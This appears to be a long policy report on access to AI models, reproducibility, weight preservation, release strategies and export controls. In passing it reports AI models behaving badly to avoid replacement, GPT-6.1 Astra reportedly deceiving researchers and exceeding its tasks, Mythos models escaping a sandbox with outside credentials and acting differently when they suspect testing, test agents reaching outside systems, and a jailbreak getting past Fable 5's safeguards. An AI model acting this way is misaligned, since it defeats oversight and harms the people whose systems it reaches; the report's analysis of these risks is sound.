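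Open weights don't guarantee a repeatable experiment either if researchers rely on someone else to host them. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) covers eight model variants. A hosting service withdrew four of them a month after the measurements. One of the four was Gemma 3, whose weights Google has published, so a reviewer could still run it on another machine, though possibly with different software or precision. The researchers could recheck part of their analysis only because they had saved 293 of the models' raw outputs. Saving outputs takes few resources and doesn't require a copy of the model, but researchers can't use saved outputs to test the model on new questions.

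### Keeping the weights of retired models

Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) promises to keep the weights of every model the company has publicly released, and of models it uses significantly in-house from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. One reason it gives is that researchers still have much to learn from past models, especially by comparing them with newer ones. It also cites users' attachment to particular models, the possibility that models have interests of their own, and safety, since Claude models in some tests had behaved badly to avoid being replaced.

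Developers have a strong scientific reason to keep at least one copy of a retired model, since deletion is permanent and storage is cheap. If a question comes up in ten years about how an early model behaved, researchers can load the weights and run the model to check. The stored copy could still be stolen, though an old model kept offline is less worrying than a new one in use.

Stored weights don't help outside scientists until somebody runs them. Anthropic says it retires models because the cost and complexity of keeping them available rise roughly in line with their number. In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, the blogger thezvi praised Anthropic's promise to preserve weights as going beyond anything he had seen from other AI companies, but he also wanted some practical form of continued access.

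Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026 but still offers it to paying users of its chatbot, and to programmers who ask for it. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* says the company intends to approve these requests liberally, but doesn't promise similar access to other models. It might be cheaper to load each retired model for a few weeks a year and let researchers book time on it. Researchers rarely need an instant reply, so the developer wouldn't have to reserve chips for every old model all year.

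### What research needs the weights

Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026), in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, set out which kinds of research a closed model can support:

| Aim of the research | Is a closed model enough? | Are open weights enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Show that some system can do a task at all | Yes | Yes |
| Find a solution that people can check, such as a proof | Yes | Yes |
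| Measure how a model behaves | Only if the version stays fixed and available | Yes |
| Compare models | Only if researchers can also separate each model from the software around it | Yes |
| Explain behaviour from a model's outputs | Only if the service also reveals enough, such as probabilities | Yes |
| Explain behaviour from a model's internal workings | No | Sometimes, but it may also take the training data or code |

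Versions matter because a product can change while keeping its name. Michaelov and colleagues cite a test of recognising prime numbers on which the results for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 shifted by up to 60% between March and June 2023. OpenAI now offers dated versions and says it won't change them in ways that affect the outputs. Angermeir and colleagues note that nobody has shown how well OpenAI keeps this promise.

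The software around a hosted model also makes the model harder to study. It may include hidden instructions, filters, a web search or a calculator. If the model gets a sum right, outsiders can't tell whether it worked out the answer or the software passed the question to the calculator. The same model can also behave differently in two products. When OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, it kept the model available to programmers, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Researchers can't use that access to repeat a study of how people used GPT-4o in ChatGPT, because it doesn't include ChatGPT's own instructions and features.

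Some experiments need the probabilities a model assigns to possible words. To test whether a model understands the physical world, researchers might give it a story about a camper who has forgotten her pillow and fills an old sweater with something. They compare the probability of "leaves", which would work, with that of "water", which wouldn't. The written reply shows only the word the model produced, which may be neither. A developer could provide these probabilities without releasing the weights, as OpenAI did for the original GPT-3. But detailed probabilities make distillation more effective, so a developer has a reason to withhold them.

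Hosted services can become less useful for research even while the model stays available. Scientists often set a model's temperature, which controls how random its word choices are, to zero so that its answers vary less. Wolfrath and colleagues did this when they used GPT-4o to read the abstracts. Anthropic's models from Claude 4.7 onwards reject any temperature except the default.

Researchers studying a model's internal workings need the numbers the model computes between the question and the answer. Michaelov and colleagues know of no closed service that provides them. Retraining experiments have to change the model's weights. NTIA cites a comment from CDT, an American digital-rights group, about researchers who used the published weights of Mistral 7B to make fine-tuning ten times cheaper. Measuring how much fine-tuning it takes to remove a model's refusals also requires the weights,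 or at least a service that allows the fine-tuning.

The hosted product is the better choice for other kinds of research. People who want to test the filters around a hosted model have to use the service, because the filters exist only there. Scientists who study how chatbots affect the public should also normally test the ones the public uses.

### Chance in a single training run

Training starts with random weights and takes the training text in a shuffled order. Both depend on a number called the random seed. If a developer repeats the training with the same data and settings but a different seed, the new model will have different weights and possibly different habits.

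For *The MultiBERTs* (2021), Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues trained BERT, Google's widely studied language model, 25 times with different random seeds. They tested how well each model could work out whom a pronoun referred to in sentences about 60 occupations. Accuracy hardly varied between models, at 62.6% plus or minus 1.2 points.

Gender bias varied far more. The researchers measured how closely each model's tendency to link men or women with an occupation followed the real proportions in the American workforce, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect match. The models ranged from 0.1 to 0.7. The training of a small added component explained some of the spread, but much of it came from the seed. A scientist with only one of the 25 models could have concluded that BERT's training method produces almost no gender bias or a great deal of it, depending on the model.

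van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, studied a more recent type of model, closer in design to today's chatbots. They took five sizes of the Pythia model, from 14 million to 410 million weights, and trained each size nine more times. With the original runs, this gave them 50 models. Training mostly went the same way every time, and models of the same size usually had similar scores.

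Models with similar scores still disagreed about many individual questions. The researchers measured this with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck. If two models give the same answer to a share o of the questions, and luck alone would produce a share e, then

κ = (o − e) ÷ (1 − e)

At the end of training, κ, the agreement between runs corrected for chance, was about 0.5. On a test with four equally common answers, two runs of the same method would agree on 25% of questions by chance. Their total agreement would therefore be 25% + 0.5 × 75%, or 62.5%, and they would disagree on about three questions in eight. More capable models would probably disagree less, because both would answer more questions correctly.

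Two of the ten runs at the largest size also went wrong, with sudden jumps in training error and sharp drops in performance. None of the 40 smaller runs stood out this way. A developer would notice such a failure during training but could easily miss a difference like the one in BERT's gender bias, which didn't affect overall accuracy.

### Whether a safety method works

Sellam and colleagues also tried to reduce the bias by giving each of the 25 models extra training on text with male and female pronouns randomly swapped. The average bias score fell from 0.42 to 0.26, and a drop this large would be very unlikely if the method had no effect (p = 0.001). But the treated models' scores still ranged from 0.0 to 0.4, so someone who compared a treated model with a different untreated one could have concluded that the method made the bias worse.

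The researchers next trained 25 new models entirely on the altered text, to see whether this worked better than adding it at the end. The average was lower still, at 0.19, but the difference could have been chance (p = 0.13). It would have looked convincing (p = 0.005) if they had accounted only for variation between seeds, and not for which occupations happened to be in the test. A reliable comparison therefore needs enough test questions as well as enough runs.

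The same problem affects claims about safety training. Suppose that the share of questions a model answers deceptively varies between training runs with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. A developer trains one model with a new safety method and one without it. The difference between the two runs has a standard deviation of 5 × √2, or about 7 points. If the variation follows a bell curve and the method has no effect, the model trained with it will still look at least 10 points better about 8% of the time. With five runs of each kind, the standard deviation of the difference between the averages falls to 5 × √(2 ÷ 5), or about 3.2 points, and the chance of such a misleading result is below 0.1%. These figures are invented because none of the studies described here measured this variation for a frontier model.

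A developer can afford ten runs of a small model. Each BERT run took 16 of Google's chips for four and a half days. But GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million to train, so 25 runs would have cost almost $2 billion, and a company with that much to spend would probably rather train one better model. Each extra run also produces another set of weights to protect. The developer could delete the weights after measuring the models, but then nobody could check the measurements or test the models for traits discovered later.

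Much safety training comes after the long and expensive main run, so developers can save money by repeating only the later stage from the same starting weights. This shows whether the safety training gives consistent results on that model, but not whether the method would work as well on a model from another main run.

How much a sample of one matters depends on the decision. A company deciding whether its finished model is safe enough to sell can test that model directly, without knowing how another training run would have turned out. The small sample becomes a serious problem when the company treats success with one model as evidence that the same method will make the next one safe.

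### Ways to reduce the loss

Developers could let outside scientists study a closed model without giving them its weights. In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) proposed that academics run interpretability tests on private models this way. The American National Deep Inference Fabric and its European counterpart already offer a similar service for open models, giving researchers free access to the internal states of widely used ones on shared machines. Running such a service for a closed frontier model would be harder, because internal states take up a lot of data and the output limits that RAND recommends would restrict their transfer. Researchers might have to work on site and take out only summaries.

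This kind of access could answer questions about the inner workings and safeguards of the strongest models that no substitute can fully answer. Researchers could repeat a study exactly only if the developer kept the same version available and gave access to people who wanted to challenge earlier findings. Shevlane suggests that somebody other than the developer could decide who gets access, or that governments could regulate those decisions. That would help, since a company has little reason to give its critics access.

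Government institutes and evaluators who work inside a company can see still more, including unreleased models and records of incidents. After the Hugging Face break-in, for example, the investigators at OpenAI could read the agents' recorded reasoning, though they couldn't run experiments on the research model. Evaluators with this access can establish what happened or whether a particular safeguard works, but other scientists can't check much of their work. A government institute could also store retired models and rerun disputed experiments, though this would put copies in another place that needs security as good as the developer's.

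Small models built for study are the best way to find out why a trait appears. The makers of Pythia, OLMo and SmolLM have published their training data, code and checkpoints along with the weights. Researchers can remove a topic from the data, train again and see what changes. Because the models are small, researchers can repeat the training with enough random seeds to distinguish the effect from chance.

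The evidence is mixed on how far such findings carry over to larger models. Van der Wal and colleagues tracked how much information about grammar and meaning the Pythia models held at each stage of training. The trend was almost identical across the five sizes, with a correlation of 0.99. Patterns learned from the training of models with 31 million weights also helped identify which runs with 410 million weights would do badly, although patterns from the smallest models did not. This second result is weaker than it looks because it depends on only ten large runs, two of which were so bad that they dominated the calculation.

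These models are tiny by current standards. Kimi K3 has nearly 7,000 times as many weights as the largest of them. The Pythia models did no better than guessing on several of the harder tests, so studying them can't reveal much about abilities that appear only in stronger models, such as planning a long deception. Findings about how training proceeds are more likely to apply to larger models than findings about how a very capable model will behave.

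The best open-weight models fill part of this gap. They trail the best closed models by only a few months, so researchers can examine, retrain and attack models with many of the same abilities. However, their developers often withhold the training data, which makes it hard to tell whether a model has learned to solve a problem or saw the answer in training. A finding about Kimi K3 may also not hold for Claude, because their developers trained them differently. If the finding holds for open models from several developers, it is more likely to apply to closed models too.

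Testing several open models can't replace repeated training runs of one model, because open models differ in data and design as well as random seed. To test a safety method, researchers could train small models at several sizes, with at least five seeds per size, and check whether the benefit shrinks as the models grow. They could then apply the method to a few large open models and compare each with its untreated version. A method that passed both tests could still fail on a frontier model, but a developer would have much better grounds for relying on it than if it had only succeeded once on the developer's own model.

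## Limits in the release policies of AI companies

AI companies mostly decide for themselves how much access outsiders get to a model, although governments have begun to intervene. Their release policies hardly ever limit the number of copies. They limit who may use the model and for what. From strictest to loosest, the main options are:

| Policy | Who can use the model | Who holds the weights | Can the developer reverse it? |
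|---|---|---|---|
| No release | At most the developer's own testers | The developer | Yes |
| Internal use only | The developer's staff | The developer | Yes |
| Vetted partners | Organisations the developer has approved | Usually only the developer | Yes, by ending their access |
| Hosted access with safeguards | Any customer, except for requests that the safeguards block | The developer | Yes |
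| Open weights | Anyone with the hardware | Anyone | No |

In the first four cases, the developer's cloud partners may also store the weights. Companies often combine these policies, for example by selling a filtered version to everyone and an unfiltered one to approved customers. They can also start with a strict policy and loosen it step by step, as in staged release. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), developers use the time between stages to watch for malicious use and study possible harms. This research can take weeks, months or years.

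### GPT-2 and staged release

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model it had trained on 40 gigabytes of internet text. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) said the company would publish only a much smaller version because of "concerns about malicious applications". In a later report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI gave the examples of people using the model to write fake news, impersonate others in emails or fill social media with abuse.

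OpenAI published the larger versions over the next nine months, ending on 5 November, the date of Synced's *OpenAI Releases 1.5 Billion Parameter GPT-2 Model* (2019). Researchers at Cornell University asked people how credible they found text from the three larger versions:

| Published | Weights | Credibility out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 | 124 million | – |
| May 2019 | 355 million | 6.07 |
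| August 2019 | 774 million | 6.72 |
| November 2019 | 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

The largest version of GPT-2 scored only 0.19 points higher for credibility, on a 10-point scale, than the version people could already download, and OpenAI said this made it more inclined to publish the largest one. This was an early use of the marginal-risk test, which considers how much risk a release would add to what is already available.

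The evidence on misuse was mixed. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", which is only weakly reassuring because GPT-2's output was hard to recognise. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the largest version's text. If GPT-2 wrote 1% of 10,000 posts, and the detector also wrongly flagged 5% of the human ones, it would flag 95 posts by GPT-2 and 495 by people.

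In its six-month update, OpenAI reported talking to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Nobody had yet published a full-size version, and two other teams had explicitly adopted staged release for their own models. OpenAI's restraint therefore seems to have influenced others during those six months. By November, other developers had published larger models, so the last three months of waiting probably prevented little misuse. OpenAI kept to its plan anyway, in order to give the field a test case of a complete staged release.

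The digital-rights group EFF criticised how OpenAI had handled the announcement, regardless of whether the company was right to withhold the model. It warned of the risks of hinting at dangers without evidence. Companies still face this criticism when they call a model too dangerous to release but publish few details.

Staged release also depends on keeping the weights secure between stages. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, as a hosted service before publishing the weights. Somebody leaked them 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*.

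### Structured access

The GPT-2 debate was mainly about which files to publish and when. In 2022, Shevlane argued that developers should instead ask what people can do with a model. A model is a tool, but it is also information that people can copy and change. Publishing the weights gives people both, while a hosted service lets them use the tool without giving them the information they would need to make their own version.

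Shevlane divides the controls on such a service into two types. Use controls determine who may use the model and for what purpose. A developer that doesn't want its model to diagnose illnesses could remove medical text from the training data, or vet customers and turn away those who want it for diagnosis. Modification and reproduction controls stop people from changing the model or rebuilding it without the use controls. They include keeping the weights and training code private and protecting them from theft. Use controls achieve little without this second type, since anyone who can retrain the model can undo the restrictions.

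Publishing only part of a system rarely prevents misuse while still allowing good uses. Microsoft researchers worried that their chatbot DialoGPT might produce offensive replies, so they published the model without the last piece of code it needed to generate text. Anyone who found a substitute online could use the chatbot without restriction, and people without the code couldn't use it at all. Shevlane concludes that there is no "sweet spot" at which people know just enough to use a technology only for good purposes.

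OpenAI's GPT-3 was an early example of structured access. Customers needed approval to use it, and those who built products on it had to meet safety standards. Shevlane notes that OpenAI had commercial reasons for this arrangement and also worried about mass-produced disinformation.

### Mythos Preview for selected partners

In early April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public. Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners* reports that Anthropic believed AI models had become better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic wanted defenders to find and fix flaws before attackers had similar models. In May it added that no company, including Anthropic, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such a model.

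Eleven outside organisations, including Google and JPMorganChase, joined the programme at its launch. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* says more than 40 others got access. They used the model as a hosted service, through Anthropic or one of three cloud companies, so they didn't need the weights.

The partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in about a month, according to the update Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Cloudflare alone found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them serious. Anthropic also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, with these results by 22 May:

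| Stage | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Rated serious by Mythos Preview | 6,202 |
| Checked by people | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as both real and serious | 1,094 |
| Serious flaws reported to the software's maintainers | 530 |
| Fixed | 75 |

The 530 reported flaws include some that Anthropic sent without a human check, at the maintainers' request. Only 14% of the 530 had been fixed, partly because many of the reports were recent and partly because the maintainers, many of them volunteers, were overloaded. A serious flaw took an average of two weeks to fix, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly. When maintainers are this overloaded, a longer head start helps only if somebody also pays for more repair work. Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in credits for using the model but only $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

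In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, security specialist Bruce Schneier called the programme "a fantastic PR move", said Mythos was no better than other models at finding flaws, and complained that Anthropic wouldn't release the details. There is fairly good evidence against his claim about Mythos. AISI found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of its simulated attacks. With Mythos Preview, Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 two versions earlier.

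Schneier's complaint about missing details is harder to dismiss. The security company VulnCheck examined Anthropic's public ledger of flaws after five months. Anthropic claimed that maintainers had fixed 421 of its findings, but VulnCheck couldn't reproduce that number from the ledger's entries. One list contained 70 standard public identifiers for flaws, while the main list contained 82. VulnCheck suspected that AI had helped produce the ledger and that nobody had reviewed it properly, though it still considered AI tools very valuable for finding flaws.

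If open models trail Mythos Preview by the four to seven months that AISI measured, attackers would get an equivalent model without safeguards between August and November 2026. The head start could have lasted longer, because Mythos Preview was an unusually large jump.

### Fable and Mythos as one model with different safeguards

On 9 June Anthropic released a successor in two forms. Claude Fable 5 went on sale to everyone, while Claude Mythos 5 replaced the preview for approved partners. Anthropic says they are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out that less than three months earlier the company had believed that no existing safeguards were sufficient.

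Fable 5 relies on classifiers to catch dangerous requests. If a classifier flags a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or one that looks like part of a distillation campaign, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead and the service notifies the user. Anthropic therefore withholds from the public the difference in ability between the two models on these subjects.

Anthropic broadened its biology restrictions, which had previously blocked only a narrow set of questions related to biological weapons. In one test, Mythos-class models were better than specialised protein models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell, even though the Mythos-class models hadn't been trained for the task. Gene therapies use such viruses, but the same skill could help someone design a dangerous one. Anthropic decided to send most biology and chemistry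 requests to Opus 4.8, and admitted that this was stricter than ideal.

The classifiers switched models in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but some users could be affected much more often. If 4% of sessions came from biologists and security specialists, for example, the classifiers could switch models in every one of those sessions and the average could still be below 5%.

Testers looked for a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets past the safeguards on almost any request. They found none in more than 1,000 hours of an open competition for rewards, but AISI made progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic judged in its technical report on the models that breaking the cybersecurity safeguards was "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". It also requires records of all use of these models to be kept for 30 days, so that it can detect attacks spread over many requests. The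 same rule applies to approved users of Mythos.

Anthropic loosened the limits over the following months. When it released Fable 5.1 in September, it still restricted Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners, as Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported. It later let security teams apply for access. Anthropic released version 5.2 on 9 November and invited organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research to apply for Mythos in *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

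Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Blocks fell by about 60% in cybersecurity and 40% in biology. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. If so, many of the earlier blocks stopped harmless work, but Anthropic's claim rests on its own tests.

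Customers can also get part of Mythos's ability without approval to use the model directly. Claude Security, a service that scans a company's code for flaws, runs on Mythos 5.2 and is open to all of Anthropic's enterprise customers. This is close to what Shevlane had in mind, since customers get help with a defensive task but can't freely ask the model to write attacks.

### OpenAI's limits on Astra

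OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, first to a limited set of organisations and then to paying customers more generally. Astra was the first model the company judged to have reached the "critical" cybersecurity threshold in its safety framework. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), such a model can potentially find and exploit unknown flaws across well-protected systems. The threshold depends on what a model can do, not on how many copies of it run. OpenAI responded by keeping the most powerful cybersecurity functions for a small group of trusted testers and selling access to the rest.

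OpenAI cancelled the planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026). In internal tests, the model had reportedly failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and taken actions beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI described the problems more mildly, saying that the model wasn't as good as the company wanted at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what work it had done.

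Vetting customers would not have solved this problem. A trusted security team is unlikely to misuse a model on purpose, but it has no special protection against a model that exceeds its instructions. The developer has to change the model, confine it more tightly or keep it off the market.

Anthropic has measured a related tendency in its own models. It ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated test environment, and most of the tasks required escaping. Mythos 5 used files or login details from outside the sandbox in 39% of the scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. Anthropic had nevertheless sold the model behind Mythos 5 to the general public as Fable 5. A company can therefore release a model with a considerable tendency to overstep, and outsiders have no shared limit for judging Anthropic's decision and OpenAI's. The 39% doesn't show that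 Anthropic was less careful than OpenAI, because the test invited escapes. The improvement to 3.1% is less certain than it looks, because the 5.2 models suspected more often than any other recent Claude model that they were being tested.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, about seven weeks after confirming that it was holding back GPT-6.1. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) says that the company used the time to establish stronger safeguards. OpenAI had also briefly paused training of its most capable systems, and resumed only after cutting off their internet access. Both OpenAI and Anthropic had reported incidents in which test versions of their models reached other organisations' systems online.

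Unlike release policies, a training pause addresses the danger that a model will reach the internet while still in training. OpenAI's customers had no access to models in training, so restricting customers could not have stopped those models from getting online. Cutting the models' internet connection addresses the danger more directly and lets training continue, but it works only if the isolation holds. The isolation failed for the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July.

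### Limits on users rather than instances

The table sets out what OpenAI and Anthropic withheld in each case:

| Model | What the company withheld | From whom | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, largest version | The weights | Everyone except research partners | Nine months |
| Mythos Preview | All access | Everyone except approved partners | Nine weeks until Fable 5 |
| Mythos 5 to 5.2 | Advanced help with cybersecurity and biology | Customers without approval | From June 2026, still in force in late November |
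| GPT-6 Astra | The strongest cybersecurity functions | Everyone except trusted testers | From September 2026 |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | The whole model | All customers | Cancelled; successor released about seven weeks later |

None of these measures capped the number of instances. Anthropic's $100 million in credits for Mythos Preview show roughly how much a restricted model can still run. At the list price of $125 per million output tokens, the credits would buy 800 billion tokens. An instance that writes 50 tokens a second produces about 1.6 billion a year, so the credits could keep about 500 instances writing continuously for a year. Input tokens would use up part of the credits, but partners could also pay for more.

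When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it planned to limit how much people could use the model because it lacked computing capacity. Subscriptions included the model until 22 June, after which subscribers would have to pay for what they used until Anthropic had enough capacity to include it again. The limit applied to ordinary subscribers, not to the approved partners whose access had the fewest safeguards.

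Limiting who can use a model makes sense when the main danger is misuse, because one criminal can do damage with a single instance. It does less to reduce the danger of many agents working together, since an approved customer can run thousands of them. Monitoring may detect some of this coordination, but only after the agents have started.

### Do safety limits serve commercial interests?

Critics accuse AI companies of using safety as a cover for business, and the charge is worth taking seriously. Announcing that a model is too powerful to release attracts publicity, as Schneier says of Mythos. Blocking distillation prevents the spread of dangerous abilities but also protects a company from competitors. Restricted access can also help sell other products, since a company that can't get Mythos 5.2 directly has a reason to become an enterprise customer and use Claude Security.

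Prices offer some evidence against the accusation that Anthropic restricts Mythos to profit from its scarcity. If it did, it would probably charge more for Mythos than for Fable, but it charged the same for both when it released version 5, and again with version 5.2. The earlier preview was expensive, though the credits offset part of the cost.

The companies also gave up sales, though perhaps fewer than it appears. When a company is short of chips, it can use them to sell an older model while it holds back the new one. Suppose it has 100,000 chips, and each would earn $3 an hour running the new model or $2.50 running the old one. Nine weeks is 1,512 hours. If the chips are busy either way, the delay costs

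100,000 × 1,512 × $0.50 = about $76 million

In an invented example, withholding a model costs a developer about $454 million if the chips it would have used stand idle instead. Anthropic's plan to drop Fable 5 from subscriptions suggests that the company had few chips to spare in June, so keeping Mythos Preview from the public for nine weeks may have cost it relatively little.

Fable's classifiers are better evidence of a real sacrifice. They gave some paying customers a weaker model, which Anthropic acknowledged would frustrate them. The 30-day records were also a problem for companies that don't allow suppliers to keep their data. Anthropic later announced a system that would run the safety checks on data stored by the customer. It let some approved security customers keep their existing exemptions until the system was ready.

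The cancelled Astra launch is probably the strongest case. OpenAI gave up a major upgrade while competing fiercely with Anthropic for business customers. It could still sell GPT-6 Astra, so it lost only the extra income from the upgrade. It also had a commercial reason for caution, because customers might leave if a model exceeded its authority inside their systems. Commercial interest can therefore favour restraint, particularly when the harm would fall on the company's own customers, but it protects other people less reliably.

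A limit can be useful even if the company profits from it, but outsiders need some way to tell whether the company would keep it once it became expensive. AISI, METR and another organisation, Frontier Design, tested the model behind Mythos 5.2 before its release, so outsiders have more than the company's word about what the model can do, but Anthropic still made the decision to release it. If companies announced in advance which test results would stop a launch, outsiders could check whether the companies kept to the rule when a valuable product failed.

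## Limits in law and international agreements

A law can bind a company's competitors too, and the company can't simply drop it as it could a limit it set for itself. None of the main laws and treaty proposals on AI sets a maximum number of copies. Some restrict who may receive the weights or when a developer may release a model, others require the developer to secure the weights, and the most ambitious would restrict training.

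### Export controls on weights

In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the US Commerce Department announced export controls on model weights. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025) describes a rule that would require a licence to export the weights of a closed model to a broad set of countries if its training had taken at least 10²⁶ operations, or single calculations. Companies headquartered in the United States or certain allied countries would not need a licence, except for exports to countries under an arms embargo.

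The rule exempted open-weight models and any closed models less powerful than the best open one, however much computing power had gone into training them. The second exemption follows the logic of the marginal-risk test, since controlling a closed model achieves little if people can download a better one. Under this exemption, every stronger open release would have freed some closed models from control.

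The same rule limited how many advanced chips each country could buy. The bureau would normally approve licences until a country reached its allocation, and refuse them after that. Companies with a general permit to build data centres worldwide had to keep at least 75% of their controlled chips in the United States and certain allied countries, and could put no more than 7% in any other single country. These chip limits came closer than any other American rule to capping instances. They would have restricted how many sessions a country could run within its borders, but not how many copies of the weights it could store.

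The US Department of Commerce's Framework for AI Diffusion created a new control number for model weights, 4E091, according to Akin's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion* (2025). Faegre Drinker's *U.S. Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule Implementing Its Framework* (2025) gives the compliance deadline as 15 May 2025. Two days before that deadline, the Trump administration announced that it was withdrawing the rule, so no company ever had to comply. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* quotes the administration's complaint that the rule "stifled American innovation". Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, describes the requirement as unenforced.

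### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026, three days after releasing Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department restricting both models under export law. The law firm Greenberg Traurig calls this the first known American action of its kind. Anthropic immediately needed a licence to give either model to any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, except lawful permanent residents. In response, Anthropic switched both models off for everyone.

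The department acted after Amazon researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards. The model found several software flaws for them and, in one case, wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Rozenshtein (2026) reports both sides' accounts in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the technique made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the flaws were minor and that other public models could also find them.

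Anthropic later tested eight other models, including its small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that all eight could write the same demonstration. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and also found no risk that other public models didn't already pose. He works for an AI security company, but his view is independent of Anthropic's tests. If both are right, the order removed an ability that anybody could still get from other models.

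The letter used a procedure that lets the department tell a single company, confidentially and without public consultation, that it now needs a licence. The Harvard Law Review finds the legal basis uncertain. The department cited a regulation on military-intelligence users from certain countries, including Russia and China, but the letter restricted foreigners from all countries. The department also cited a law that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

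The harder legal question is whether using a hosted model counts as an export. American law treats the "release" of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export to that person's home country. Someone who receives the weights has clearly received the technology, but a user who types a question into Fable 5 receives only an answer.

The government could reply that a model's answers are enough to imitate it through distillation. The Harvard Law Review responds by comparing this to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which a machine translates into object code that people can barely read. A skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from the object code, but the regulations still don't treat giving a foreigner object code as a release. Rozenshtein suggests that particular dangerous answers could instead count as controlled technology themselves,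 but the letter named the two models and not any kind of answer.

Rozenshtein thinks export law applies most clearly to the weights. But a control on Anthropic's weights alone would have affected the company's foreign staff, including some of the people needed to repair the safeguards, and not its customers, because the weights never leave the company's servers. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export law to foreigners' remote use of controlled technology, which suggests that many legislators thought existing law didn't cover it.

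The company Legion Legaltech sued the government on 23 June, but negotiation ended the controls a week later. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the government first let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5. The letter of 26 June waived the licence for these organisations and for their and Anthropic's foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the department had assessed the risk of "diversion", meaning that the model might reach someone the department hadn't approved. Mythos 5 had weaker safeguards than Fable 5 but came back first, presumably because the government could approve its users one by one.

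The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, after about 18 days away. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that it says blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time, though the classifier also stops more programming requests that are harmless. The company promised to give the government early access to major new models and their safeguards, report serious jailbreaks quickly, and provide staff and computing power for joint research.

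Throughout the dispute, Anthropic could store and run as many copies as it liked. The government controlled people's access to a service, using a law that Congress had written mainly for things that cross borders.

### Review before release

Ten days before the letter to Anthropic, President Trump signed an executive order meant to rely on cooperation. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) opens by rejecting "overly burdensome regulation" and tells officials to design a voluntary process in which developers offer their most advanced models to the government for up to 30 days before release. Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* notes that the order expressly creates no licensing or permit requirement.

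A model's skill triggers review, as in OpenAI's and Anthropic's own policies. The Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency had 60 days to develop classified tests of hacking ability and set the threshold for a "covered frontier model", according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*. A developer therefore can't use public documents to check whether its model meets the threshold.

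OpenAI went through a version of this process before officials had finished designing it. O'Brien (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* that the company launched GPT-5.6 on 26 June for only about 20 customers, all approved by the government. According to TechCentral, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, accepted the testing but wrote, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers". OpenAI called the arrangement temporary and later put the model on general sale.

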